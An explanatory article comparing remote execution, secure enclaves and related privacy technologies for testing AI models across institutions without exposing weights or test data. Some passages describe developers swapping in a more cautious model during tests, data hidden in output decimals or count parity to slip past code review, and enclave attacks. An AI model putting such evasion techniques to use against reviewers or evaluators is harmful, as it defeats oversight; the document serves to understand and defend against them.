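# Privacy-enhancing technologies for AI evaluation across institutions: remote execution, secure enclaves, secure multi-party computation and differential privacy compared

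## The problem of testing one institution's model with another's data

Privacy-enhancing technologies are techniques for computing with information that some participants are not allowed to see. They are now used in AI evaluation because a good test of an AI model often needs things that different institutions own and will not show each other, such as the model itself, unpublished questions, a hospital's records, or the logs of a chatbot's users.

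An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator gives the model a set of inputs (for a language model, written prompts), then collects and scores the outputs. The model consists mostly of its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training and used to compute outputs from inputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the program that runs them can use the model, change it or pass it on. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. HumanEval, for instance, consists of short programming problems, each with tests that a correct program passes.

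A test involves up to three institutions. The developer owns the model, the evaluator is the outside institution that tests it, and the data holder keeps the records or questions that the test uses. An evaluator that writes its own questions is also the data holder.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AI companies increasingly rely on outside tests to judge whether a model is safe to release. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to give evaluators "appropriate" access. In practice, evaluators often get only black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read answers but cannot see inside the model, and they may have days rather than weeks to work.

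### What each side hides

The developer's most valuable secret is the model's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars. A leaked copy would let competitors benefit from that investment and make the model's abilities available to anyone who wants to misuse them. A developer may also want to protect the model's architecture, its training methods, the details of its safety guardrails, and the training data, which can include users' personal data or material that invites a copyright suit. If an interface returns the probability that the model gave to each possible next word, the evaluator gets steadier measurements from fewer runs, but can also work out part of the architecture. Developers therefore have reason to object to even modest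 requests for more access.

Data owners also have reasons not to share their test data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) mentions test sets that governments keep secret for national security and prompts that are private auditors' intellectual property. A hospital owes its patients confidentiality whatever the purpose of the test. A developer that knows the questions can also train its model to do well on them.

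The last of these worries, benchmark contamination, has been measured the most. It occurs when a test score is inflated because the model or its developer was exposed to the test material beforehand. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes: a crawler collects the benchmark files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the items; a fine-tuning dataset contains similar questions; or someone deliberately adds the items to the training data to raise a model's leaderboard rank.

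*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports experiments on four public base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, and the models could keep writing after they answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other items from the same benchmark, with the correct answers, although none of these were in its prompt. By a strict count, it reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 96% of HumanEval. Marking every leaked item wrong lowers its average score from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first of the four models to last. That correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items anyway, but reproducing them word for word leaves little doubt that it had seen them before.

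*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much exposure to test items raises a model's score, which cannot be inferred from the model's ability to recite them. The study used 2,048 small programming tasks with four possible answers each, where the right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out from the task. Singh trained paired copies of two models, giving each copy in a pair the facts for a different half of the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and rewording the tasks barely reduced the gain. Because the training repeated each fact many times, the result shows that exposure raises scores but is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

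The benchmarks that ERNIE reproduced are public, so anyone can scrape them. An unpublished test can't be scraped, but its questions could still leak during testing, when they have to reach the model.

### Who takes the risk

Most evaluators send their prompts through the developer's API to a model on the developer's servers, so the weights stay with the developer. Encryption protects the prompts in transit, but they reach the developer in plain text, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals*, and the developer can read and store them. The evaluator must also trust that the model behind the API is the one the public will get.

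Developers can promise to keep an evaluator's test prompts private. Under a zero-logging policy (also called "zero data retention"), the developer agrees not to keep the prompts once the model has answered, and a contract can add that nobody will train on them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that such measures "have long kept external test prompts confidential". That may well be true, and neither Bucknall and colleagues nor Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a case in which an evaluator's private prompts leaked through an API into training.

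The promises give the evaluator a legal claim and the developer a reason to take care, but they give outsiders no way to check compliance. Bucknall and colleagues find it unclear whether developers apply zero-retention terms to external evaluations, and whether an outsider could verify that they follow them. A developer acting in good faith can also include prompts in a later training run by accident. A contract helps only an evaluator who can show a breach, which is hard when the training data is secret and, as Singh notes, a search for exact matches misses paraphrases and translations. Some benchmark makers hold back their best material for this reason. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and kept the fully private one away from commercial interfaces.

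Alternatively, the developer can give the evaluator the model. The evaluator runs it on its own machines, so nobody else sees the prompts, but the developer carries the risk. This is trivial with an open-weight model, because its weights are already public. With a proprietary model, it creates what *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls the copy problem. Whoever receives information controls it from then on, and only the law or social pressure restrains them. Charnock and colleagues recommend borrowing non-disclosure agreements and on-site reading rooms from other industries, and both reduce the risk. But the developer cannot check that the evaluator is honouring a non-disclosure agreement, just as the evaluator cannot check a developer's zero-logging promise. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no external evaluator that has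 received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for such tests, writes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that one side therefore has to take the risk. Google DeepMind and several partners ran the evaluation described there in 2026 to try to spare both sides that risk. A neutral intermediary that sees everything and reports only the score could also do this, if the two sides can find one they trust, but it would know more than either of them and somebody would have to monitor it.

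### The argument for mutual privacy

Bucknall and colleagues argue that external evaluation of proprietary models cannot work well without what they call mutual privacy, in which neither the developer nor the evaluator learns the other's secrets. They also argue that current methods fail to provide this, especially for the evaluator.

Let P(D) be the information the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and R(E) the information the evaluator needs from the developer for the test. If these sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. Similarly, let P(E) be the information the evaluator wants to keep from the developer, and R(D) the information the developer needs from the evaluator for the test. The privacy problem is mutual when both P(D) ∩ R(E) and P(E) ∩ R(D) are non-empty.

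A thorough evaluator wants to know about a model's architecture, training data and internal activity, all of which the developer guards. The developer, in turn, needs assurance that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits and protects whatever it gets to see. The developer doesn't need to read the test questions for its model to be tested on them, but the simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator at work, which exposes questions the evaluator wants to keep secret.

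Evaluators are at a disadvantage partly because the API lets the developer see everything while the evaluator can verify nothing. They also have less bargaining power, since external evaluations mostly rest on voluntary agreements and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse. Bucknall and colleagues found that technical remedies proposed by other researchers also favour the developer. Two schemes for auditing a model with cryptographic proofs assume that the developer sees the whole audit, and in another the developer reads and approves all of the evaluator's code. They add that a badly drafted law forcing developers to give access could put developers at a disadvantage instead. Their evidence about current practice is thin because developers do not publish the exact terms on which evaluators work, but the API favours the developer whatever the terms are.

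One objection to so much secrecy is that nobody can tell whether a test is good if nobody can see it. Bucknall and colleagues accept that this is a problem and suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators, or that secrecy could vary with the sensitivity of the subject. A second objection comes from experience. After the evaluator now called METR audited one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. The reply is that developers can supply more information without seeing the test, and that independence is worth some duplicated effort. I think this only half answers the objection, because an engineer who does not know what the auditors are looking for cannot tell which information the auditors lack.

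### Two cases and two adversaries

Two invented cases serve as examples throughout. In case A, an evaluator has 1,000 secret prompts and a developer has a model with secret weights. The evaluator wants to know how well the model performs on the prompts, but neither side will show the other what it has.

In case B, a researcher (the evaluator) wants a model's error rate on 1,000 patient records held by a hospital (the data holder), and on a subgroup of 50 of those patients. MedPerf, a platform from the industry consortium MLCommons, already solves part of this problem by bringing medical models to the institutions that hold the data, so the records never leave. But the reported error rates can still reveal information about individual patients. Suppose the hospital reports 10 errors among the 50 patients and later, after one patient has withdrawn, 9 errors among the remaining 49. Anyone who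 sees both results and knows who withdrew can tell that the model was wrong about that patient.

How much protection either case needs depends on the kind of adversary expected. A curious, or "semi-honest", adversary follows the agreed protocol but looks at and remembers everything it can. A cheating, or "malicious", adversary departs from the protocol whenever doing so helps it. Trask, Messing and colleagues draw the same distinction for the operator of a computer, who can look at all the data on the machine, or run a different program from the one requested and send back false results.

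In case A, a curious developer reads the 1,000 prompts as they arrive, and a cheating developer swaps in a more cautious version of the model during the test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and changed the engine's behaviour to pass it. An AI developer would not need such recognition software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place. A zero-logging promise stops neither kind of developer, because it leaves the prompts readable and relies on the developer's restraint. Evaluators can misbehave too. A curious evaluator studies the outputs for hints about the model's architecture, and a cheating one adds queries unrelated to the test in order to extract the model.

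### The five parts of structured transparency

Keeping secrets is only part of what the two sides in case A want. They also want a score that they can believe. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues use the term structured transparency for arrangements that allow an agreed use of information and prevent other uses, and they divide the task into five parts. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, carry the division over to outside tests of AI models, and Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort their technical safeguards under the same headings. Applied to case A, the parts are these:

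- Input privacy: while the test runs, the developer does not see the prompts and the evaluator does not see the weights.
- Output privacy: nobody can work back from the released score to the weights or to the prompts.
- Input verification: the evaluator can check that the weights are those of the model the developer named, and the developer can check that the prompts come from the evaluator it agreed to work with.
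- Output verification: both can check that the score came from running the agreed test on those weights and those prompts.
- Flow governance: both have a guarantee that the test will serve only its agreed purpose, and that neither can change the terms or order another run alone.

The framework's parts conflict. An evaluator who may not inspect the model needs some other proof that it is the right one, and without that proof every gain in privacy makes verification harder. The framework also assumes that somebody else has already decided which flow of information is desirable. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues expressly leave that question aside and ask how to enforce the decision.

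Remote execution sends code to the data and returns only an approved result. It mainly addresses input privacy for the data holder. Secure enclaves are hardware-isolated parts of a computer whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read. They address input privacy for both sides and, through a signed statement of which code is running, output verification. Secure multi-party computation is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. It addresses input privacy through mathematics instead of special hardware. Differential privacy addresses output privacy by setting a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the probability of any published answer.

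## How remote execution works

Remote execution needs only a server that the data holder controls and someone to check the incoming program and the outgoing result. It needs no special hardware or new cryptography. PySyft, OpenMined's free Python library, organises this exchange. OpenMined's tutorial follows one job from start to finish, in which an outside researcher wants to analyse a breast cancer dataset held by a laboratory manager.

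### One job in PySyft

The data holder sets up a server, uploads two versions of the dataset, and creates a login for the researcher. The private version contains the real records, while the mock version has the same format but invented content. The researcher can read the mock version freely. For the private version, she gets only a pointer, a name that contains none of the data but lets her code refer to it. The server blocks her from opening the records themselves.

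In OpenMined's *Part 3*, she writes an ordinary Python function and tries it on the mock copy. The function splits the records into training and test sets, rescales the measurements, trains a simple statistical classifier, and returns two accuracy scores. The scores aren't meaningful yet because the patients are fictional, but she now knows the function runs.

She then turns the function into a code request with two policies. The input policy names the data that the function may use. The output policy tracks repeated runs and can, for example, cap their number. She attaches the request to a project with a short description of the study, so that the reviewer knows what the code is for. Until the data holder approves the request, running it on the real data produces an error.

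OpenMined's *Part 4* switches to the data holder, who reads the description and the code, then runs the function on the mock copy. His results match the researcher's exactly because she fixed the random seed that decides how the records are split. He then runs the function on the real records and approves the request, checking the result against the dataset's privacy policy before it goes out.

Case B, in which a researcher wants a model's error rate on 1,000 hospital patients and on a subgroup of 50, could go through the same steps:

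1. The hospital publishes a mock table with the real column names and 1,000 invented patients.
2. The researcher writes a function that runs the model on every row, compares its output with the recorded diagnosis, and counts the errors in the whole table and in the subgroup.
3. She submits the function, the model and a statement of purpose. Her input policy covers this one table, and her output policy allows one run.
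4. A reviewer at the hospital reads the code and runs it on the mock table. The model does no better than chance there, because somebody made up the diagnoses.
5. The reviewer runs it on the real table and gets 120 errors among the 1,000 patients and 10 among the 50.
6. The reviewer decides that these two counts give no patient away, and the researcher receives them. The model's error rate is 12% overall and 20% in the subgroup.

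### What remains exposed

The raw records never leave the hospital, so the copy problem does not arise for them. The researcher has seen only 1,000 fictional patients and two numbers, and has nothing confidential to lose or misuse.

The hospital sees everything the researcher sends: her question, her code and the model's weights. If the model belongs to a developer who wants to keep the weights secret, that developer has to trust the hospital with them. Leaving the model on the developer's servers and calling it through an API would not help, because the researcher's code would then have to send patient records out of the hospital. Remote execution protects whichever asset stays where it is. In case A, the developer could take the data holder's role and run the evaluator's program next to the weights, but it would then see all 1,000 secret prompts.

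The researcher also has to trust that the hospital ran the approved code on the real data. A cheating hospital could drop the patients with poor scans, use last year's table, or invent both counts, and she could not tell from the numbers she receives. A hospital testing somebody else's model has little reason to cheat, but a company under audit has more. Beers and Toner list safeguards against such cheating as future work, giving the examples of a company that deletes some of its model's logged predictions before an audit or swaps in a different model. Remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which code is running, would show her that the approved code ran, but not that the table was complete.

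The released answers can still leak records. For example, if a patient withdraws from the subgroup and the error count drops from 10 to 9, the two counts together show that the model made an error on that patient's record. Each count looks harmless alone, so a reviewer would catch the problem only by comparing every new request with everything the hospital had already released to anyone. Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to the answers.

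Mock data can pose some risk to the data holder if they are made by lightly altering real records. OpenMined describes mock data as risk-free, which is true if the values are invented. Mock data can also be too clean. If the real table has missing ages and two spellings of the same diagnosis, the researcher's function may crash or, worse, miscount without warning, and she cannot inspect the real rows to find out why.

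### Why reading the code is not enough

Everything above depends on the person who reads the code. OpenMined tells data holders to check each request against their own release rules and to watch for malicious code. The function in its tutorial has about a dozen lines and calls a well-known library, so a careful reader can follow it. But the description includes a step that uses a tool called LabelEncoder and the code does not, yet the fictional data holder approves the request as meeting his expectations. The omission is harmless, but a review is supposed to catch discrepancies like this.

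A dishonest researcher would hide patient data better, inside results that look ordinary. Suppose that her function also returns the model's average confidence, which normally has many decimals. Nobody needs more than the first three, so the code could overwrite the rest with a patient's date of birth. The value 0.87319620514 looks like an ordinary average but contains the date 14 May 1962. The hospital can stop this by rounding every output. Rounding does not stop a function that changes the error count by at most one, so that an even number means a certain patient has HIV and an odd number means he does not. A reviewer would notice this trick in a dozen lines of code, but in a few thousand lines could mistake it for a rule for handling missing values.

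Running the code on the mock copy first does not rule this out, because the researcher also has that copy and can write a function that detects the mock patients and behaves properly on them. Volkswagen's software similarly detected emissions tests and lowered the car's emissions while they ran.

Code review also has a mathematical limit. The logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some programs never reveal a diagnosis and others do, so no procedure can check every program for this. The theorem is about arbitrary programs, however, and a reviewer can refuse any program that is too complicated to follow. This works for counts and averages but works badly for AI evaluation, where the request usually comes with a large body of library code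 and a model whose weights nobody can inspect for hidden behaviour.

### Logging in instead of sending code

Many data holders have long used a different arrangement, the secure research environment. The researcher logs in to a computer the data holder controls and works directly on the records, usually after the data holder has removed the names. She cannot copy anything out, and staff check the tables she wants to take away. Some of these environments are locked rooms that she has to visit.

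The researcher needs no mock copy there, and she would spot the missing ages and double spellings within minutes. But because she can see patients' records, she could recognise a neighbour or photograph the screen, so the data holder has to vet her as well as her output, using contracts and training. Beers and Toner list secure facilities and lengthy legal agreements among the reasons outside studies of AI systems are hard to scale. *OpenMined*, a case study the nonprofit supplied for the UK government's collection of AI assurance techniques, adds that on-site auditors depend on the host's rules and computing resources, and that having to be there limits who can audit and when.

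With both remote execution and logging in, the data holder controls what is released, and the released tables can leak information in the same way. Remote execution exposes less data when the researcher can specify the calculation in advance, as in case B. If she needs to look at real rows to find out what is odd about the data, logging in is better.

### Dailymotion and LinkedIn

The first use of PySyft on social media platforms came out of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, technology companies and civil society groups. New Zealand and France founded it after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 and streamed the attack on Facebook. The members' promises included examining whether recommendation algorithms push users towards extremist material. Outsiders cannot study this without records that the platforms do not share.

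In 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter began a project with OpenMined to build the tools for such research. According to the *OpenMined* case study, by the end of the first phase in November 2023 the nonprofit had installed PySyft at LinkedIn and at Dailymotion, a French video platform, and four outside researchers had sent queries to them. The queries ran on logs of how users interacted with the recommendation systems. The first researcher produced descriptive statistics so that the others could plan their projects. The answers came with differential privacy, and each company set its own privacy budget, the total privacy loss it would accept. (Beers and Toner also mention a similar collaboration with Twitter, but the case study counts only two deployments.)

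Beers and Toner describe the Dailymotion study in more detail. The company uploaded a table that linked each video's title and tags to a measure of how strongly its algorithm recommended the video, and gave the researchers mock data. The researchers proposed to test whether more suggestive videos were amplified more, and submitted their code with an explanation of the method. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content.

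This was a successful trial of the workflow, and Beers and Toner report that it made an extensive legal review unnecessary. It was weaker as an audit because the finding favors the company, which had prepared the data and accepted the question, and the researchers could not independently check that the table was complete. The question was also about suggestive videos, whereas the Christchurch Call exists to combat terrorist ones.

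OpenMined's case study concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight of AI systems. That is much broader than its evidence from four researchers at two willing companies, which shows that a company can answer the researchers' questions without handing over its logs. The case study also warns that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. PySyft does seem to have one advantage over ordinary APIs. A company that builds an API for auditors decides in advance which audits are possible, while PySyft lets researchers write their own code against the company's internal tools, although the company can still refuse to run it.

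### Childhood tumours in two countries

A data holder can refuse to accept arbitrary code so that it doesn't have to review it. *Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies to Enable International Data Sharing* (2025), a UK Government Digital Service blog post, describes a pilot that takes this approach. The pilot connects NHS England's disease registry with the US National Cancer Institute for research on very rare childhood tumours, some of which affect fewer than two children per million each year. Neither country has enough cases for good statistics, and exporting patient records is slow and sometimes impossible.

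The pilot runs on a commercial platform called Duality. Researchers choose from a menu of counts, averages, cross-tabulations, histograms and survival analyses, and write no code. Each query runs behind both institutions' firewalls, and each site sends only totals. A secure enclave decrypts the totals and adds them, so neither institution sees the other's totals. The system then adds random noise to each combined figure, at a differential privacy setting of ε = 1, and hides any result below 5. The team chose these values after tests with dummy data and advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

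The menu makes the trick with the odd and even counts impossible, because the researcher doesn't supply the program. Hiding small results would not have stopped the leak in case B, since 10 and 9 are both above the threshold, so noise has to prevent that leak. The threshold also limits what researchers can learn when the disease is this rare. Among ten million children, a tumour that affects fewer than two per million each year produces fewer than 20 new cases a year, and a table that splits those cases by age and stage will soon have counts below 5.

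GDS reports that the English registry got through its approval process in roughly two months, whereas an international collaboration typically takes over a year. This is one case, reported by the government that ran it, but the gap is large. The researchers had not yet produced any real statistics when GDS published the post in October 2025, so the case is evidence of faster approval but not of the quality of the results. The menu does not include running an AI model on each patient's record, so case B would not fit.

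### MedPerf: sending the model to the hospital

MedPerf, the MLCommons platform for testing medical AI, is the closest real counterpart to case B. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) explains how it works. A committee, which might include clinicians, researchers and regulators, defines a medical task and registers three containers (packages that hold a program and the software it needs to run). The first converts a hospital's records into a common format, the second holds a model, and the third scores the model's outputs against the correct labels. Other developers can then submit their own models in the same form. The hospital downloads the containers, runs them on its own records, and decides whether to upload the scores. MedPerf's central server coordinates the work and stores results, but never holds the models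 or the patient data.

Nobody at the hospital can tell what a model will do by reading its weights. *MedPerf*, an earlier white paper by Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2021), therefore limits what unfamiliar code can do. The code gets no network access and only restricted access to local files. Experts have vetted the scoring code, which many benchmarks share. A person at the hospital must approve every evaluation and every upload. A malicious model could still compute anything from the records, but the information could get out only through a few scores that someone else's code calculates. These restrictions are a better defence than inspecting the weights, though they depend on the hospital's staff setting them up correctly.

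The largest test in the 2023 paper by Karargyris and colleagues was the Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge, which sent 41 models that outline brain tumours on scans to 32 hospitals on six continents. Zenk, Baid and colleagues found in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) that the models failed in ways specific to particular data. MLCommons reports that researchers in a later study trained a model for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on 10,208 scans from 53 sites, then tested it through MedPerf on 1,568 scans at seven sites in North America and Europe.

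A model in this line of research reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another, according to the trade press article *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026). The article doesn't name the model or the institutions or give the number of scans, so the figures are more an illustration than a measurement, but they show why testing at several hospitals matters. If both institutions had tested the same number of scans, the pooled accuracy would have been 79%, which would have hidden the difference between them.

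Remote execution also makes such a gap hard to explain. The model may do badly with one hospital's scanners or patients, or the hospitals may have labelled their scans differently. MLCommons says that each institution has typically had its own expert mark the tumours, and that differences in experience lead to inconsistent labels. Since no outsider can compare the hospitals' scans directly, nobody can easily tell which is the cause. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), which compares MedPerf with other platforms for research across hospitals, gives it credit for security and auditing but only partial credit for harmonising data from different sites.

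MedPerf's other weakness is that the model travels to the hospital, as in case B. The hospital can then copy it, and Karargyris and colleagues note that an attacker can sometimes use a model to reconstruct the data it learned from, which in medicine means data about other hospitals' patients. In 2023 they left model protection to the models' owners and to future versions of MedPerf, with contract terms forbidding reverse engineering in the meantime. In an account of an early enclave prototype built with Intel and the University of Notre Dame, MLCommons says that MedPerf's manual approval process gave hospitals full control but did not scale well as requests increased. The prototype attached the hospital's rules to the dataset so that software could enforce them.

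In August 2026, MLCommons and Google Cloud launched a version of MedPerf that runs in secure enclaves. Mitchell reports that neither the participants nor Google can see the patient data or the model's code during a test, and that the system proves which code is running before releasing any records to that code. This gives developers the protection they lacked when their models went to the hospitals. But the tests run on Google's machines, so the patient records have to go there too, and their privacy depends on the enclave instead of the hospital's firewall.

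## How secure enclaves work and where they fail

Whoever runs a server can normally read everything on it. Cloud providers use a program called a hypervisor to divide each physical machine into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The hypervisor can read the memory of all of them, and an operating system can read the memory of the programs that run on it. A secure enclave is meant to prevent both from reading the memory inside it, which is why MedPerf can now run its tests on Google's machines.

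### Keeping the machine's operator out

Encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a processor needs unencrypted data to calculate with. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains that running a model requires full access to its weights, inputs and outputs. An enclave keeps this unencrypted data inside the processor. A built-in circuit encrypts enclave data when the processor writes it to the memory chips and decrypts it when the processor reads it back, using a key that stays in the processor. An operator who copies the contents of the memory chips gets only encrypted data (ciphertext).

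The processor also blocks the operating system and hypervisor from the enclave's memory, and switches off the debugging tools that would let an engineer pause a program and look at its data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that software alone cannot enforce these restrictions, because whoever controls the machine can disable the software.

Intel's older technology, SGX, isolates a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, so existing AI software runs with few changes, but the parties must trust everything inside the virtual machine, including its operating system. Protecting so much memory also led to weaker encryption. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that SGX on personal computers covered at most 512 megabytes, and that the server versions cover up to a terabyte but no longer detect whether someone has altered the memory or restored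 old contents. The server versions also encrypt the same data the same way each time, so an observer can recognise repetitions. The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 exploit these weaknesses.

### Checking the code and releasing the keys

Isolation helps only if the right program is inside the enclave. To let people check this, the hardware computes a hash of the program as it loads, called the measurement. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second program with the same hash. The measurement usually also covers the earlier stages of starting the machine.

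Remote attestation lets someone far away rely on the measurement. The hardware puts the measurement in a document and signs it with a private key that the chip maker has certified. A key server, which stores decryption keys and releases them under fixed rules, can then check the signature and compare the measurement with the one its owner approved. It releases the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the measurements match.

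With an enclave, case A's test of a secret model on 1,000 secret prompts could go like this:

1. The two sides agree on a program that loads a model, runs the prompts, scores the answers and outputs one number. The program contains neither the weights nor the prompts, so both sides can read all of it.
2. Each side builds the program from the source code and calculates the measurement. Both get the same value, which might begin 7c1e.
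3. The developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts the prompts with their expected answers, each with its own key. They upload the files to the machine, whose operator can open neither.
4. The operator starts the enclave. The program inside generates a public key, with which anyone can lock a message, and a private key that unlocks it. The hardware signs a document containing the measurement and the public key.
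5. The developer's key server checks the signature, confirms that the measurement begins 7c1e and matches to the end, and checks that debugging is off. It locks the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it. The evaluator's key server makes the same checks and sends the key to the prompts.
6. The program unlocks both keys, decrypts both files and runs the test. The model answers 712 prompts correctly, and the program sends out a signed score of 71.2%.
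7. The enclave shuts down, and both key servers refuse any further request.

The test keeps the prompts hidden from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. Neither can repeat it alone, because each needs the other's key. But the program has to score the answers itself, perhaps with a second model inside the enclave. If human experts grade the answers instead, they have to see the outputs, which may reveal the prompts.

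### Who holds the keys

Pattern Labs and Anthropic apply the same steps to commercial services. They call this confidential inference, which means running a model so that only the enclave sees the weights, the user's data or both. They compare three places to put the developer's key server. The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can change the access rules and decrypt the weights, and so could the provider. A server on the developer's premises avoids this, but the developer has to secure it and write software that checks attestations correctly. A key server inside the enclave never exposes the key, but many enclaves have no permanent storage to keep it in.

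The key server's list of approved measurements must be kept up to date, wherever the server runs. If someone finds a vulnerability in an old version of the program and the server still accepts that version, an attacker can start it and get the keys.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design the company was working on for its own models. Most of the software that serves Claude stays outside the protected area, where engineers can change it often. A small program called the loader decrypts the data, passes it to the AI chips and encrypts the results. The loader runs only code that Anthropic's build server has signed. The signature shows that several of the company's engineers have reviewed the code. For the time being, Anthropic relied on its cloud providers for physical security and the hypervisor.

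This suits a company protecting its own weights better than an outside evaluation. An evaluator who approves the loader has not approved the code that the loader will later accept because Anthropic's engineers approved it. Anthropic mentions that it was exploring a remedy in which other parties check the trusted code and run their own key servers. Case A depends on that arrangement, because a developer that controls the only key server also decides which code may read the evaluator's prompts.

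### Adding a GPU

Large language models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once and are separate from the main processor. An enclave in the main processor does not protect data inside the GPU or on its way there. NVIDIA therefore added enclave features to its Hopper GPUs and their successor, Blackwell. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that these features extend protection beyond the processor and its memory to the GPU.

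Usually, a virtual machine protected by TDX or SEV-SNP first checks the GPU's attestation, then sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU. The processor enclave decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the channel. The GPU decrypts them into its private memory and disables debugging and performance counters during the calculation. Each of the two key servers in case A would have to check both the processor's and the GPU's attestations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler version in which only the GPU is an enclave and the processor passes on data it cannot read. If an AI chip lacks enclave features, engineers can reserve it for the processor's enclave, but the data then travels to it unencrypted.

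Companies can now rent this equipment. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announces that Google Cloud's service for joint computation supports Hopper GPUs, and that Apple's private AI service on Google's machines combines TDX with Blackwell GPUs.

The largest models, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic put at up to a few trillion weights, need many GPUs at once. One trillion weights of one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes, which requires at least 13 Hopper H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) noted that GPU enclaves did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, though NVIDIA had suggested that the next generation would.

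OpenMined cites a slowdown of under 5% for such enclaves, and Lugani and Narjala promise "minimal performance impact" without giving a number. Both sources have a stake in the result, since OpenMined promotes such evaluations and Google sells the machines. The figure is plausible for a test like case A, because most of the extra work comes from encrypting data as it passes between processor and GPU. Loading a model with 30 billion two-byte weights transfers 60 gigabytes, but this happens only once, and 1,000 prompts of 500 words add only about 3 megabytes.

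The slowdown should be larger when data constantly moves between the processor and the GPU, for example because the model does not fit in the GPU's memory or keeps calling tools that run on the processor. Two institutions can measure the slowdown beforehand by running an open-weight model of similar size with the protection on and off. It rarely matters for an evaluation that runs only once, though it would be a serious problem for a company serving millions of users. A ten-hour test takes ten and a half hours with a 5% slowdown and twelve hours with a 20% slowdown.

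### What the two sides have to trust

An enclave replaces trust in the machine's operator with trust in several other parties. The first is the chip maker, which designs the isolation and certifies the signing keys. If one of those keys leaks, anyone who obtains it can sign a false attestation. Outsiders also have trouble checking the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed NVIDIA's system from the outside in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* and found it proprietary, highly complex and partly undocumented.

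Many customers rely on an attestation service to check signatures. If the cloud provider runs that service, the provider is vouching for its own machines. Google therefore lets customers of its joint-computation service have Intel's attestation service do the check instead, before any key server releases a key. Google then doesn't run the check, but on machines with Intel processors, Intel both makes the chip and runs the check.

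A more recent attack exploited firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that researchers at ETH Zurich found a way for a malicious cloud provider to read and change the memory of virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP, and to forge their attestations. The attack worked every time and needed no physical access. AMD's security model treats the motherboard's firmware as untrusted because cloud providers control it, but the protection depended on that firmware behaving properly.

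Control of the host machine is also enough to exploit other flaws in AMD's processors. StackWarp lets a malicious host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). *SKYFALL* describes a way for privileged software to recover data from such machines. AMD issued updates for Fabricked and StackWarp. A key server can require a machine to be up to date, so such flaws are dangerous mainly until the fix arrives, and afterwards to anyone who does not require the update.

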